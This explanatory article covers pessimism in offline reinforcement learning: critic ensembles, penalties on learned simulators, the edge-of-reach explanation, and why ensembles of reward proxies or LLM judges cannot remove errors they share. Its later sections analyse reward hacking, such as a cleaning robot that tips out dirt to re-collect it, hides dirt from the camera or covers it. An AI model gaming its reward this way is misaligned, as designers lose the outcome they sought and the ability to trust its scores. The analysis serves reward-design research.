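Shared targets have worked well outside the ant mazes. REDQ uses them online, where new experience can correct a value that is too high. EDAC uses them offline and trains the critics to have different gradients. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) introduced LB-SAC, which also takes a shared minimum but trains on larger batches. It beat both SAC-N and EDAC on average over D4RL's robot data and trained considerably faster. *Diffusion Actor-Critic* (2024) uses the mean minus a multiple of the spread as a shared target. That rule did worst in the MSG experiments, but Diffusion Actor-Critic outperformed earlier methods on nearly all the D4RL tasks it was tested on. Its policy has to stay close to the data, so it can choose fewer unfamiliar actions whose values a faulty penalty might raise.

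Keeping the policy close to the data also seems to make shared targets work in mazes. ReBRAC, the method in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combines two TD3-style critics with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. On the medium "play" maze, it scored 84.0, compared with 85.9 for MSG.

Independent targets also did well in later work. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combined them with a diffusion policy and applied pessimism only in the actor's update. Their average score on the medium and large mazes rose from 63.3 with 2 critics to 74.0 with 4 and 85.2 with 64. They didn't test shared targets. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025), in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite Ghasemipour and colleagues for the view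 that a large ensemble may be redundant when it takes the minimum, because its members stop being independent. They report that more expressive ensembles of critics substantially improved their method on tasks that require joining parts of recordings.

Leading methods of 2026 still train their critics on shared targets. Sochopoulos and colleagues train ten critics on one pessimistic target for mazes with a four-legged robot, following the setup in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026). Their formula, as printed, subtracts only about 0.16 standard deviations, so even a penalty that builds up over many steps stays fairly small. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* also tested whether its agents could join short recordings. On the maze tasks, agents trained on segments of at most four maze cells did almost as well as those trained on the original, longer recordings.

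A pair of critics also still helps. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removed one critic from ReBRAC and from FQL, another leading offline method, and both performed worse on a large ant maze and a robot arm task. Its own method, ALBUM, uses a single critic and no target network.

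## Does pessimism about a learned simulator work for the reason given?

An offline agent can also be pessimistic about a learned simulator. The simulator lets the agent try actions that the dataset lacks, but its errors can mislead the agent just as a critic's can. In 2020, two groups proposed penalising the agent wherever the simulator is uncertain, and scores rose. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave agents a perfect simulator and found that the penalties had mostly been compensating for a different fault.

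### Training inside a simulator

Most offline methods of this kind build on MBPO, the model-based method that REDQ competed with online. They work as follows.

1. Several networks learn from the dataset to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. This ensemble is the dynamics model.
2. The agent starts from a recorded state and follows its current policy inside the model for k steps. Such a simulated run is called a rollout.
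3. A SAC agent trains on a mixture of simulated and recorded steps.
4. The agent returns to step 2 with the updated policy.

Rollouts are short because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so errors compound.

A learned simulator is appealing because it lets the policy move away from the recorded behaviour. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) took recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the rewards so that the robot also had to jump. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new rewards, and MBPO, which has no special protection for offline use, reached 2,971. On a similar task, in which a four-legged robot had to run at a 30-degree angle, MBPO scored 14, while the best recorded episode scored 2,312.

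The usual explanation for such failures is model exploitation, in which a policy trained inside a learned simulator learns actions that the simulator wrongly predicts will do well. If the recordings contain no dives, for example, the simulator might predict that a diving robot lands upright at high speed. The policy would then learn to dive, with no new experience to correct the error.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies in a learned simulator without safeguards. Performance in the real environment rose at first, but on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d it could drop quickly after a few hundred policy updates. They took this as a sign that the policy was over-exploiting the model.

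### MOPO's penalty and its lower bound

MOPO changes one thing in the procedure above. It replaces each simulated reward r with

r̃ = r − λ · u(s, a)

where u estimates the simulator's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent then trains on the reduced rewards as usual.

The argument for this formula starts from how simulator errors affect returns. Suppose the simulator gets the rewards right but predicts a next state worth 12 when the real one is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, this error raises the simulated return by 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. Yu and colleagues prove that the gap between a policy's simulated and true returns is exactly the discounted sum of such errors over the steps the policy takes in the simulator. If λu is at least as large as the error at every step, subtracting it from every reward gives a return that can't exceed the true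 one.

Suppose policy A has a simulated return of 900 and a total penalty of 300, while policy B has a simulated return of 700 and a total penalty of 50. MOPO selects B because its penalized return is 650, against 600 for A, and B's true return is then at least 650. The theorem also guarantees that the selected policy's true return is below any rival's by at most twice the rival's total penalty, as in Jin and colleagues' guarantee for pessimistic value estimates.

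The theory requires an upper bound on the simulator's error, which nobody has in practice. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it would also set λ to 99, so a distance of 0.01 between the predicted and true distributions of the next state would lower the reward by almost a full point. Yu and colleagues therefore tune λ instead.

MOPO uses a heuristic for u. Each network in the ensemble predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and u is the largest of those standard deviations. The penalty therefore depends on the uncertainty that individual networks predict, whereas *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says the penalty in methods like MOPO is typically based on disagreement within the ensemble. The networks could predict different next states and still incur almost no penalty if their standard deviations were all small.

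### An absorbing state and an adversarial simulator

MOReL uses disagreement directly, and it applies a threshold instead of a gradual penalty.

1. Four networks learn to predict the next state.
2. For each state and action, the method computes the largest distance between any two of their predictions.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, the simulated step proceeds normally.
4. If it is above the threshold, the simulator moves the agent to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward at every step.

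The resulting simulator heavily penalizes leaving familiar territory. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return there can exceed its true return only by a margin that shrinks as the simulator becomes more accurate on the steps it treats as familiar. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, and an error of 0.001 in the predicted distributions allows an excess of about 20. But in their experiments, the simulated return never substantially exceeded the real one.

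How much this design can lose depends on when the best policy first has to enter unfamiliar territory. With the same rewards and discount factor, and with other errors set aside, the loss is at most 200 × 0.99^T, where T is the number of steps before that happens. This bound is about 181 if T is 10, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless, and 1.3 if T is 500. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, while MOReL ends the simulated episode at the first risky action.

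RAMBO, a 2022 method, has no separate penalty. It keeps training the simulator alongside the policy in a two-player game, where the policy learns to raise its value in the simulator and the simulator learns to lower that value while still fitting the recorded data. Suppose the data are compatible with two predictions of an action's outcome, one worth 9 and one worth 2. The simulator moves towards the prediction worth 2, so the policy chooses a well-recorded action worth 5 instead. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes RAMBO and the penalty methods as ways of preparing for the worst simulator, or nearly the worst, that the data allow.

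### Scores and recent versions

The table gives average scores on 12 D4RL datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, as the 2020 papers reported them.

| Method | Treatment of the simulator | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | No simulator | 4.1 |
| MBPO | Trusts it | 23.5 |
| MOPO | Subtracts a penalty from the rewards | 36.7 |
| CQL | No simulator; lowers the values of unseen actions | 54.9 |
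| MOReL | Sends the agent to HALT | 64.4 |

With its penalty, MOPO scored higher than MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was Hopper's medium-expert data, a mixture of expert and mediocre recordings, where the score fell from 56.0 to 23.7. The penalty also raised the score from 2,971 to 4,017 on the jumping task and from 14 to 2,531 on the angled run. These results fit the explanation that simulator errors were the problem, which most later work accepted.

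Scores have risen a good deal since then. Sims and colleagues list results on a later version of the same 12 datasets, where MOPO averages 70.3 and RAMBO 67.7. MOBILE, a 2023 method that penalises disagreement between the networks about the value of the next state, averages 80.0. EDAC, which doesn't use a simulator, averages 76.0.

Penalties and absorbing states are still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains them as a defence against a model that "hallucinates" profitable outcomes in unknown regions. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a different algorithm, PPO, to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated run when it leaves the trusted region. This is equivalent to MOReL's absorbing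 state with a reward of zero instead of a strongly negative one.

In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) consider worst-case methods such as RAMBO too pessimistic. Their method, PhyB, draws ten simulators from a larger pool and estimates the value of the next state under each. It then averages the five lowest values, giving more weight to the lower ones. At the default setting, a simulator whose value is 0.33 higher than another's gets about 37% as much weight. PhyB averaged 91.0 over 18 datasets, against 68.0 for RAMBO and 65.1 for MOReL. On the three medium-expert datasets, scores were generally higher when Lin and colleagues reduced the pessimism by drawing fewer simulators or keeping more of the values.

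### A perfect simulator makes the penalty methods fail

If simulator errors are the problem, a simulator without errors should solve it. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned simulator with the benchmark's true dynamics and changing nothing else. A perfect simulator has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty is zero, and methods that differ only in their penalties become identical. The table compares MOBILE, the strongest penalty method in the study, with RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose, over six runs per dataset.

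| Dataset | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned simulator | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
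| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

With the true simulator, MOBILE lost more than 80% of its score on five of the nine datasets. Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail", which is too strong for HalfCheetah, where two of the three scores hardly changed. But if simulator errors were the only problem, MOBILE should not have lost this much on any dataset.

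The failure also appears before the simulator is perfect. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, Sims and colleagues blended the learned simulator's predictions with the true ones. MOPO failed as the blend approached the truth, even though they tuned its penalty coefficient over values from 1 to 200.

They extend the conclusion to every method with an uncertainty penalty, including MOReL. This goes further than the experiment, which used short rollouts and SAC, while the published MOReL trains its policy with a policy gradient method on rollouts that Ni and colleagues put at up to 500 steps. The experiment therefore shows what happens when MOReL's penalty vanishes from the short-rollout procedure, but not how MOReL itself would do with a perfect simulator.

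### States at the edge of reach

With the true simulator, the only remaining difference from online learning is that each rollout stops after k steps instead of running to the end of the episode. Sims and colleagues argue that this creates edge-of-reach states. A state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout, but no policy can reach it earlier.

Suppose an agent stands on a line of positions numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and at each step it can stay or move one position to the right. Every reward is 0, so every true value is 0. The simulator is perfect. All rollouts start at position 0 and last three steps. An agent that moves right at every step generates the following data.

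| Step | State | Next state | Value used in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Critic's estimate at 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Critic's estimate at 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Critic's estimate at 3 |

Training updates the critic at positions 0, 1 and 2, because the agent acts there. The rollout ends when the agent reaches position 3, so that position appears only as a next state and no target ever corrects the critic's estimate there. Training still updates the critic at a position where only some rollouts end. A rollout in which the agent stays put once ends at position 2, but the agent acts from position 2 in other rollouts.

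Suppose the critic initially estimates the value of position 3 as 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for moving right from position 2 is 4.95. The error then spreads, giving estimates of 4.90 at position 1 and 4.85 at position 0, and the actor learns to walk to position 3. Further simulation only produces more of the same data.

If the critic were a table, the error would stay at 5. But when training raises a neural network's estimate at position 2, its estimate at position 3 changes too. Suppose the estimate at position 3 is always 1.1 times the one at position 2. Each round of updates then multiplies both by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089. The estimate at position 3 reaches about 11.7 after ten rounds and about 25,000 after a hundred, even though the environment contains no reward.

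This is a new form of the problem of unseen actions. A simulator supplies data on any action the policy chooses, but short rollouts leave some states from which the agent never acts. The agents in the experiment already took the minimum of two critics, but the collapse still occurred on most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets.

MOPO's theorem remains valid. With a perfect simulator and no penalty, it guarantees the best policy, but only if the learning algorithm finds the best policy for the simulator it is given. Training on short rollouts with bootstrapped values doesn't ensure that. If the rollouts had run to the end of each episode, no state's value would have been left uncorrected in this way.

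### Evidence for the explanation

Sims and colleagues first checked whether simulator errors could explain the high values. They trained agents in the learned simulator without a penalty, and the critic's estimates rose above 10 billion. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that receives the same reward r at every step has a value of 100r, so estimates that high would require rewards of about 100 million per step. The table compares the average reward per step that the agents collected with the reward the true environment would have given.

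| Dataset | Reward in the learned simulator | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Rewards below 10 can support a value of at most 1,000, so the explosion must have come from the critic's own estimates rather than from false rewards in the simulator. An accurate simulator still isn't enough for a good policy, as the true-simulator test shows.

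A second experiment isolated the edge-of-reach states. An agent started inside a small square and moved around a flat plane with known dynamics. Episodes lasted 30 steps, but rollouts lasted only 10.

- Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training.
- The policy then began to aim for states and actions that it hadn't tried, whose values could be overestimated.
- After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and performance collapsed. The final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary point at the edge.

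Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced the critic's estimates with the correct values at edge-of-reach states only. This affected 0.4% of the states the agent encountered and restored learning completely, which is strong evidence for the mechanism in this environment. The evidence on the robot tasks is less direct because the correct values are not known there.

### Why the penalties had worked

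A learned simulator's uncertainty tends to grow with distance from the recorded data, and edge-of-reach states also tend to lie far from the data. A penalty meant for simulator errors therefore also discouraged the agent from heading for those states. On three datasets, Sims and colleagues found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among critics, which is high at edge-of-reach states. These correlations are only moderate, so the penalties only roughly corrected a problem their designers hadn't identified. That problem remains even when a better simulator makes the penalties smaller.

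The original experiments couldn't have revealed this. If a penalty covers both simulator errors and uncorrected values, adding it raises scores whichever of the two was lowering them. Sims and colleagues could separate the two because they removed the supposed cause and kept everything else the same. The same check applies to any pessimistic method. If the method is supposed to correct a particular error, it should become unnecessary when that error is removed. If it collapses instead, the penalty was also doing something else.

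### RAVL moves the pessimism to the critics

Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL) drops the penalty on the simulator and, like SAC-N, takes the minimum over all its critics in the target. It uses ten critics on every dataset but one, which gets 30, and adds EDAC's term that keeps the critics' gradients different. The critics tend to disagree at edge-of-reach states, where none of them has been trained, so the minimum is low there. On the plane, they disagreed significantly more at those states than at others.

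In EDAC, the same minimum over the critics penalises actions that differ from the recorded behaviour. RAVL trains mostly on fresh simulated data in which the current policy chooses both the action and the next action, so its critics are trained on the policy's actions wherever the rollouts go. RAVL's policy can therefore move further from the recorded behaviour than EDAC's. On HalfCheetah's medium and medium-replay data, RAVL scored 78.7 and 74.9, compared with 65.9 and 61.3 for EDAC.

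With a learned simulator, RAVL averaged 77.3 on the 12 datasets, between EDAC's 76.0 and MOBILE's 80.0. Its advantage appears with the true simulator, where it kept its full score. Part of that stability may come from tuning, since Sims and colleagues chose the weight of the gradient term separately for each dataset, while MOBILE had no penalty left to tune. But tuning alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 103.5 and 7.7 on Walker2d's medium-expert data. Like other ensembles with shared targets, RAVL does not protect against an overestimate that all its critics share.

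Sims and colleagues don't claim that simulator errors are harmless in general. The learned simulators for these robots are very accurate over a few steps, so the edge-of-reach problem is the main one. On tasks with camera images, they found that RAVL did better when they kept an uncertainty penalty on the simulator. RAVL with the penalty averaged 37.6, against 35.5 for the same agent with the penalty alone, a small difference compared with the spread between runs.

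### Lengthening the rollouts instead

Ni and colleagues tested the mechanism in another way. If the problem comes from bootstrapping at the end of short rollouts, longer rollouts should reduce it, because the critic's estimate at the end of an H-step rollout has a weight of γ^H in the target. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this weight is 0.97 for three steps, 0.53 for 64 steps and 0.006 for 512 steps. The rest of the target comes from simulated rewards, which are more reliable if the simulator is good.

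Their method, NEUBAY, has no uncertainty penalty. It trains 100 simulators with layer normalisation, which keeps the predicted states from diverging over long rollouts. Each rollout uses one simulator throughout, and the agent remembers the whole episode, so it can learn to adapt to whichever simulator it is in. NEUBAY uses the simulators' disagreement only to decide when to end a rollout, which it does when the disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. On most tasks, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

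Stricter stopping rules made rollouts shorter and allow a direct comparison on the 12 robot datasets.

| A rollout stops when disagreement exceeds | Average score |
|---|---|
| The highest level in the dataset | 80.1 |
| The level of 99.9% of recorded steps | 69.6 |
| The level of 99% of recorded steps | 45.1 |
| The level of 90% of recorded steps | 22.5 |

Shorter rollouts stay closer to the data, where the simulator is most accurate, yet they did far worse. When scores collapsed, the critic's estimates were much higher than the agent's actual returns. This is what the edge-of-reach explanation predicts and the opposite of what simulator errors alone would cause.

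Adding a small MOPO-style penalty to NEUBAY made little difference on average. The score was 80.4 with a coefficient of 0.2 and 80.1 with no penalty, but it fell to 57.4 with a coefficient of 5. The effect varied widely between datasets. On Hopper's medium data, a well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, so pessimism about the simulator can still help when the recordings are narrow. In the ant mazes, whose recordings are also narrow, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. Ni and colleagues had to choose the coefficient separately for each dataset that benefited, and did so by running the policies in the true environment, which a real offline agent can't do.

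## How does a wrong estimate differ from a wrong objective?

Pessimistic critics and simulators protect an agent from estimation error, the gap between a learned estimate and the quantity that training aims at. Objective misspecification is the gap between that quantity and what the designers want. An agent with perfect critics and a perfect simulator would still do the wrong thing if its reward were wrong.

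In the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warn designers that "you often get what you ask for". If success is measured by the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt every morning and clean it up. The designers want a clean floor, which is harder to measure than the amount of dirt. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) adds that a robot rewarded for not seeing any messes might close its eyes.

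| | Estimation error | Objective misspecification |
|---|---|---|
| The gap | Between an estimate and the true value of the training reward | Between the training reward and what the designers want |
| In a cleaning robot | The critic expects dirt under a sofa where there is none | The reward pays for dirt that the robot tipped out itself |
| More data of the same kind | Usually shrinks it | Leaves it unchanged |
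| Members of an ensemble | Often disagree | Agree once they have learned the reward |

### What critics learn from a flawed reward

Suppose the designers want reward r, but the agent trains on r + g, where g is the flaw. Any policy's value under r + g is its true value plus the expected discounted sum of g. In the convergence proof for clipped double Q-learning, the gap between the two critics shrinks to zero because both move towards the same target. The flaw g changes that target equally for both critics, so it cancels from their difference and the gap shrinks just as fast. Both critics, and therefore their minimum, converge to the optimal values for r + g.

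Fujimoto and colleagues' convergence theorem requires the reward to have finite variance but doesn't require it to be the right reward, so clipped double Q-learning can converge to the optimal values for a wrong one. Training each critic on its own target doesn't correct the reward either, because each critic is then an ordinary Q-learner and converges to the same values.

Suppose a robot is cleaning a floor with one unit of dirt on it, and that collecting the dirt or tipping it back out takes one step. The designers want a reward of +1 each time the dirt leaves the floor and −1 each time it returns. The training reward includes the +1 but omits the −1, so g is +1 whenever the robot tips the dirt out and 0 otherwise. The table gives the values at the start, with a discount factor of 0.99.

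| Behaviour | True value | Discounted sum of g | Value under the training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the dirt and stop | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Collect it, tip it out and repeat | 0.50 | 49.75 | 50.25 |

Both critics learn a value of 50.25 for collecting the dirt, because that value is calculated on the assumption that the robot will keep tipping it out. Their minimum is therefore also 50.25. A larger ensemble would give the same number, and so would the mean minus any multiple of the spread, since the spread is zero.

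Neural-network critics never agree completely, so some penalty remains in practice. Its size depends on the critics' starting weights and how much data they have, not on g. The penalty could deter the robot from tipping out dirt for a while if that behaviour were unfamiliar, and in offline learning it might do so permanently if nobody had recorded the behaviour. Pessimism would then prevent the bad outcome only because the behaviour was rare in the data, and it would penalise a new and better way of cleaning just as much.

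*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the spread of an ensemble of critics and the disagreement among people who label rewards, and assumes that some function of the two bounds the size of the reward misspecification. The assumption is reasonable where people disagree because the goal is ambiguous. It fails for the robot if every labeller scores by dirt collected, because both measures are then zero while the reward is wrong by 1 on every tipping step.

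### Why experience corrects only the estimate

When an agent tries an overrated action, it sees the action's true reward and lowers its estimate. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback.

Critics that learn from their own estimates don't always get this benefit. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a tree of seven states has rewards only at its ends, which the agent visits least. The critic's values there stay wrong for a long time, and it uses them to update the values of every state above. Kumar and colleagues proved that in some problems the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. But the environment still contains the information needed to correct the critic, and better sampling can help the critic learn from it. Kumar and colleagues' method gives more weight to steps whose targets are likely to be accurate.

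Further experience does not correct a flawed reward. Each time the robot collects dirt it has tipped out, it receives the +1 its critic predicted, and more experience only brings the critic closer to 50.25. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) traces this to self-observing states, where the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum, every visit to the shower confirms the false reading.

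They also proved that no learning rule can get around this without further assumptions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and any true reward can be paired with any pattern of corruption, then every possible world has a mirror world where the agent observes the same rewards but a state worth 0.9 is worth 0.1. The agent must behave the same way in both worlds, so any gain in one is matched by a loss in the other. Its worst-case loss is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

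Everitt and colleagues constructed environments where at most two states are corrupt and an agent still does almost as badly as possible, even if it knows that corruption is rare and reasons about which rewards to believe. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 at every step. The agent prefers the state with the highest observed reward, and it can't check whether that state is corrupt.

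### Taking the minimum of several proxies

Designers can't write down r, but they may have several reward proxies for it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested combining them by averaging, by taking the minimum or in some other way, and noted that some bad behaviour might affect all of them. It described combining either several physical implementations of the same reward or different proxies for the same goal. Two scales that weigh the dirt are implementations of the same reward, so they protect against a broken scale but not against tipping. Only a different proxy, such as a camera image of the floor, could catch that.

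Under the guarantee for pessimistic scores, an agent that picks the option with the highest score loses little if the score isn't too high for that option and is nearly right for some good option. The minimum of several proxies avoids overrating an option exactly when at least one proxy doesn't overrate it. That proxy can be a different one for each option, so none of them has to be reliable everywhere.

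The table scores four behaviours out of 10 for a robot with two proxies.

| Behaviour | True quality | Dirt collected | Camera image of the floor | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor and stop | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Tip dirt out and collect it again | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tip dirt out behind the sofa, out of view, and collect it again | 2 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

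If the robot knew only the first three behaviours, the minimum would select the right one, although each proxy alone would select a bad one. Both proxies overrate the fourth behaviour. Its minimum is 7 points too high, and the robot loses 6 points of true quality by choosing it. A third proxy would help only if it measured dirt behind the sofa. One such gap is enough to cause this failure, because choosing the highest minimum favours options that every proxy overrates.

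Whether proxies can compensate for each other's errors depends on what kind of errors they are. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed rewards and sorted them into three types.

- Misweighting: the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong importance. A traffic controller might care too little about acceleration, which affects emissions, compared with commuting time.
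- Wrong ontology: the proxy uses a different measure for the same concept, such as dirt collected instead of a clean floor.
- Wrong scope: the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area, such as one room of a building.

Taking the minimum of several proxy rewards can fully prevent overestimation caused by wrong weights. Suppose the true reward weighs commuting time and emissions equally, while one proxy weighs them 0.9 to 0.1 and another 0.1 to 0.9. The true reward is the average of the two proxies, so their minimum never exceeds it. The same holds whenever the true weights are a weighted average of the proxies' weights. The minimum can still underrate a plan. A plan that scores 10 on commuting time and 0 on emissions gets 1 instead of its true 5, while a plan that scores 6 on both gets its true 6. If the true reward also includes road noise and both proxies omit it, no weighted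 average of the proxies equals the true reward, and the minimum can overrate a plan.

### Putting proxies on a common scale

A minimum compares scores directly, so it is meaningful only if the scores are on the same scale. If one proxy runs from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 10, the minimum is almost always the second proxy's score, and the first rarely affects the result.

Reward models have a less obvious version of this problem. Most learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person has marked the better one. The training objective depends only on the difference between the two scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore leaves the fit unchanged. If each model learns a different constant, they write, the median and minimum across the ensemble are "meaningless".

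Suppose model 1 scores responses A and B at 2 and 1, while model 2 scores them at 0 and 1. The minimum is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks higher. Adding 10 to both of model 2's scores doesn't change how it ranks them, but the minimum becomes 2 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks higher. Eisenstein and colleagues remove this arbitrary offset with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a text is toxic, don't need this penalty.

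The scale can be undetermined too. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies models that predict both a mean score and a standard deviation for each response. Multiplying both by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all the means, doesn't change any predicted preference. Two fixed thresholds solve this problem, but they require additional labels because the preference pairs don't contain this information. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding a threshold of 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1.

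Proxies can also differ in accuracy even when their units match. Suppose two proxies are in the same units as the true quality of responses, which has a standard deviation of 1. One proxy is nearly exact, and the other adds errors with a standard deviation of 3. The minimum of the two averages 1.2 below the true quality, and the gap varies between responses because of the poor proxy's noise.

One remedy is to replace each score with the quality it predicts. A score of 3 above average from the poor proxy predicts a quality only 0.3 above average, since a tenth of the variance in its scores reflects quality. But the minimum then keeps almost every response close to the average or below it, so an excellent response scores much like a slightly good one. This minimum rarely overrates anything, but it underrates the best response so much that the guarantee allows a large loss. A proxy that scored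 everything at zero would be an extreme case of the same defect. Safety therefore requires that at least one proxy doesn't overrate a given option, but useful results also require some good option that no proxy in the minimum greatly underrates.

### The error that all proxies share

Suppose the proxies are on a common scale, and proxy i scores an option at

sᵢ = q + c + uᵢ

Here q is the option's true quality, c is the error that all the proxies share at that option, and uᵢ is the error specific to proxy i. The first two terms are the same for every proxy, so they come out of the minimum:

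min(s₁, …, s_J) = q + c + min(u₁, …, u_J)

Taking the minimum of several proxies' scores does not remove an error c that they all share. If the true value q is 2, c is 3 and three proxies have individual errors of −1, 0 and 1, their scores are 4, 5 and 6, and the minimum is still 2 too high. The mean, the median and the mean minus a multiple of the spread also keep the shared error, because adding c to every score adds c to each of these results.

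Adding proxies lowers the minimum further, which can push the final score below q, but it seldom removes the incentive to exploit the shared error c. If the individual errors are about the same size for every option, the minimum falls by about the same amount for all of them, and the options with the largest shared error keep their advantage.

The mean makes the effect easy to calculate. If each proxy's error has a variance of 1 and any two proxies' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error over J proxies is

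1/J + (1 − 1/J) · ρ

Averaging shrinks the first term toward zero as J grows, but the second term approaches ρ. Suppose an agent picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good candidates whose scores have normally distributed errors. With one proxy, the winner's score is too high by 3.24 on average. The table shows how this overestimate changes with more proxies.

| Number of proxies | Overestimate, correlation 0 | Overestimate, correlation 0.25 |
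|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.62 |

With a correlation of 0.25, half the overestimate remains however many proxies the designers add, because the overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation and √0.25 is 0.5. Unlimited proxies reduce it only as much as four independent ones would. Searching a million candidates instead of 1,000 raises the overestimate with unlimited proxies from 1.62 to about 2.4.

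The errors of recent language models used as judges are at least this strongly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three datasets.

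Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Five weaker open-weight models had a correlation of 0.20. Adding them to a panel of six frontier judges made it equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, up from 1.9, but the first three models alone had the most accurate majority vote. These judges gave verdicts instead of continuous scores, so the figures don't transfer exactly to the table.

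When taking the minimum of several proxies, how often they all overrate an option together matters more than their pairwise correlations, which don't determine it. Suppose three proxies each overrate an option half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. All three might do so together a quarter of the time, or never. In Kohli's main dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

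### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that the proxies' scores alone are not enough to determine the shared error. If h is a number that varies from response to response and averages zero, then adding h to the quality of each response and subtracting it from every proxy's error changes the shared error but leaves every score, and every disagreement between proxies, the same.

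Suppose three reward models all score response A at 7 and response B at 5. A may be the better response, or the models may all overrate A by 3 because it is longer, in which case its quality is 4 and B is better. Both explanations fit the scores, and adding a fourth model with the same length bias would not help distinguish them.

Disagreement measures only the individual errors. If the shared errors have a variance of 0.25 and the individual ones 0.75, as in the table with correlation 0.25, five proxies have an average disagreement (the variance of their scores around their mean) of 0.6, and their average error has a variance of 0.4. Raising the shared variance to 4 would raise the variance of the average error to 4.15 but leave the average disagreement at 0.6, so a designer who monitored disagreement would not notice the change.

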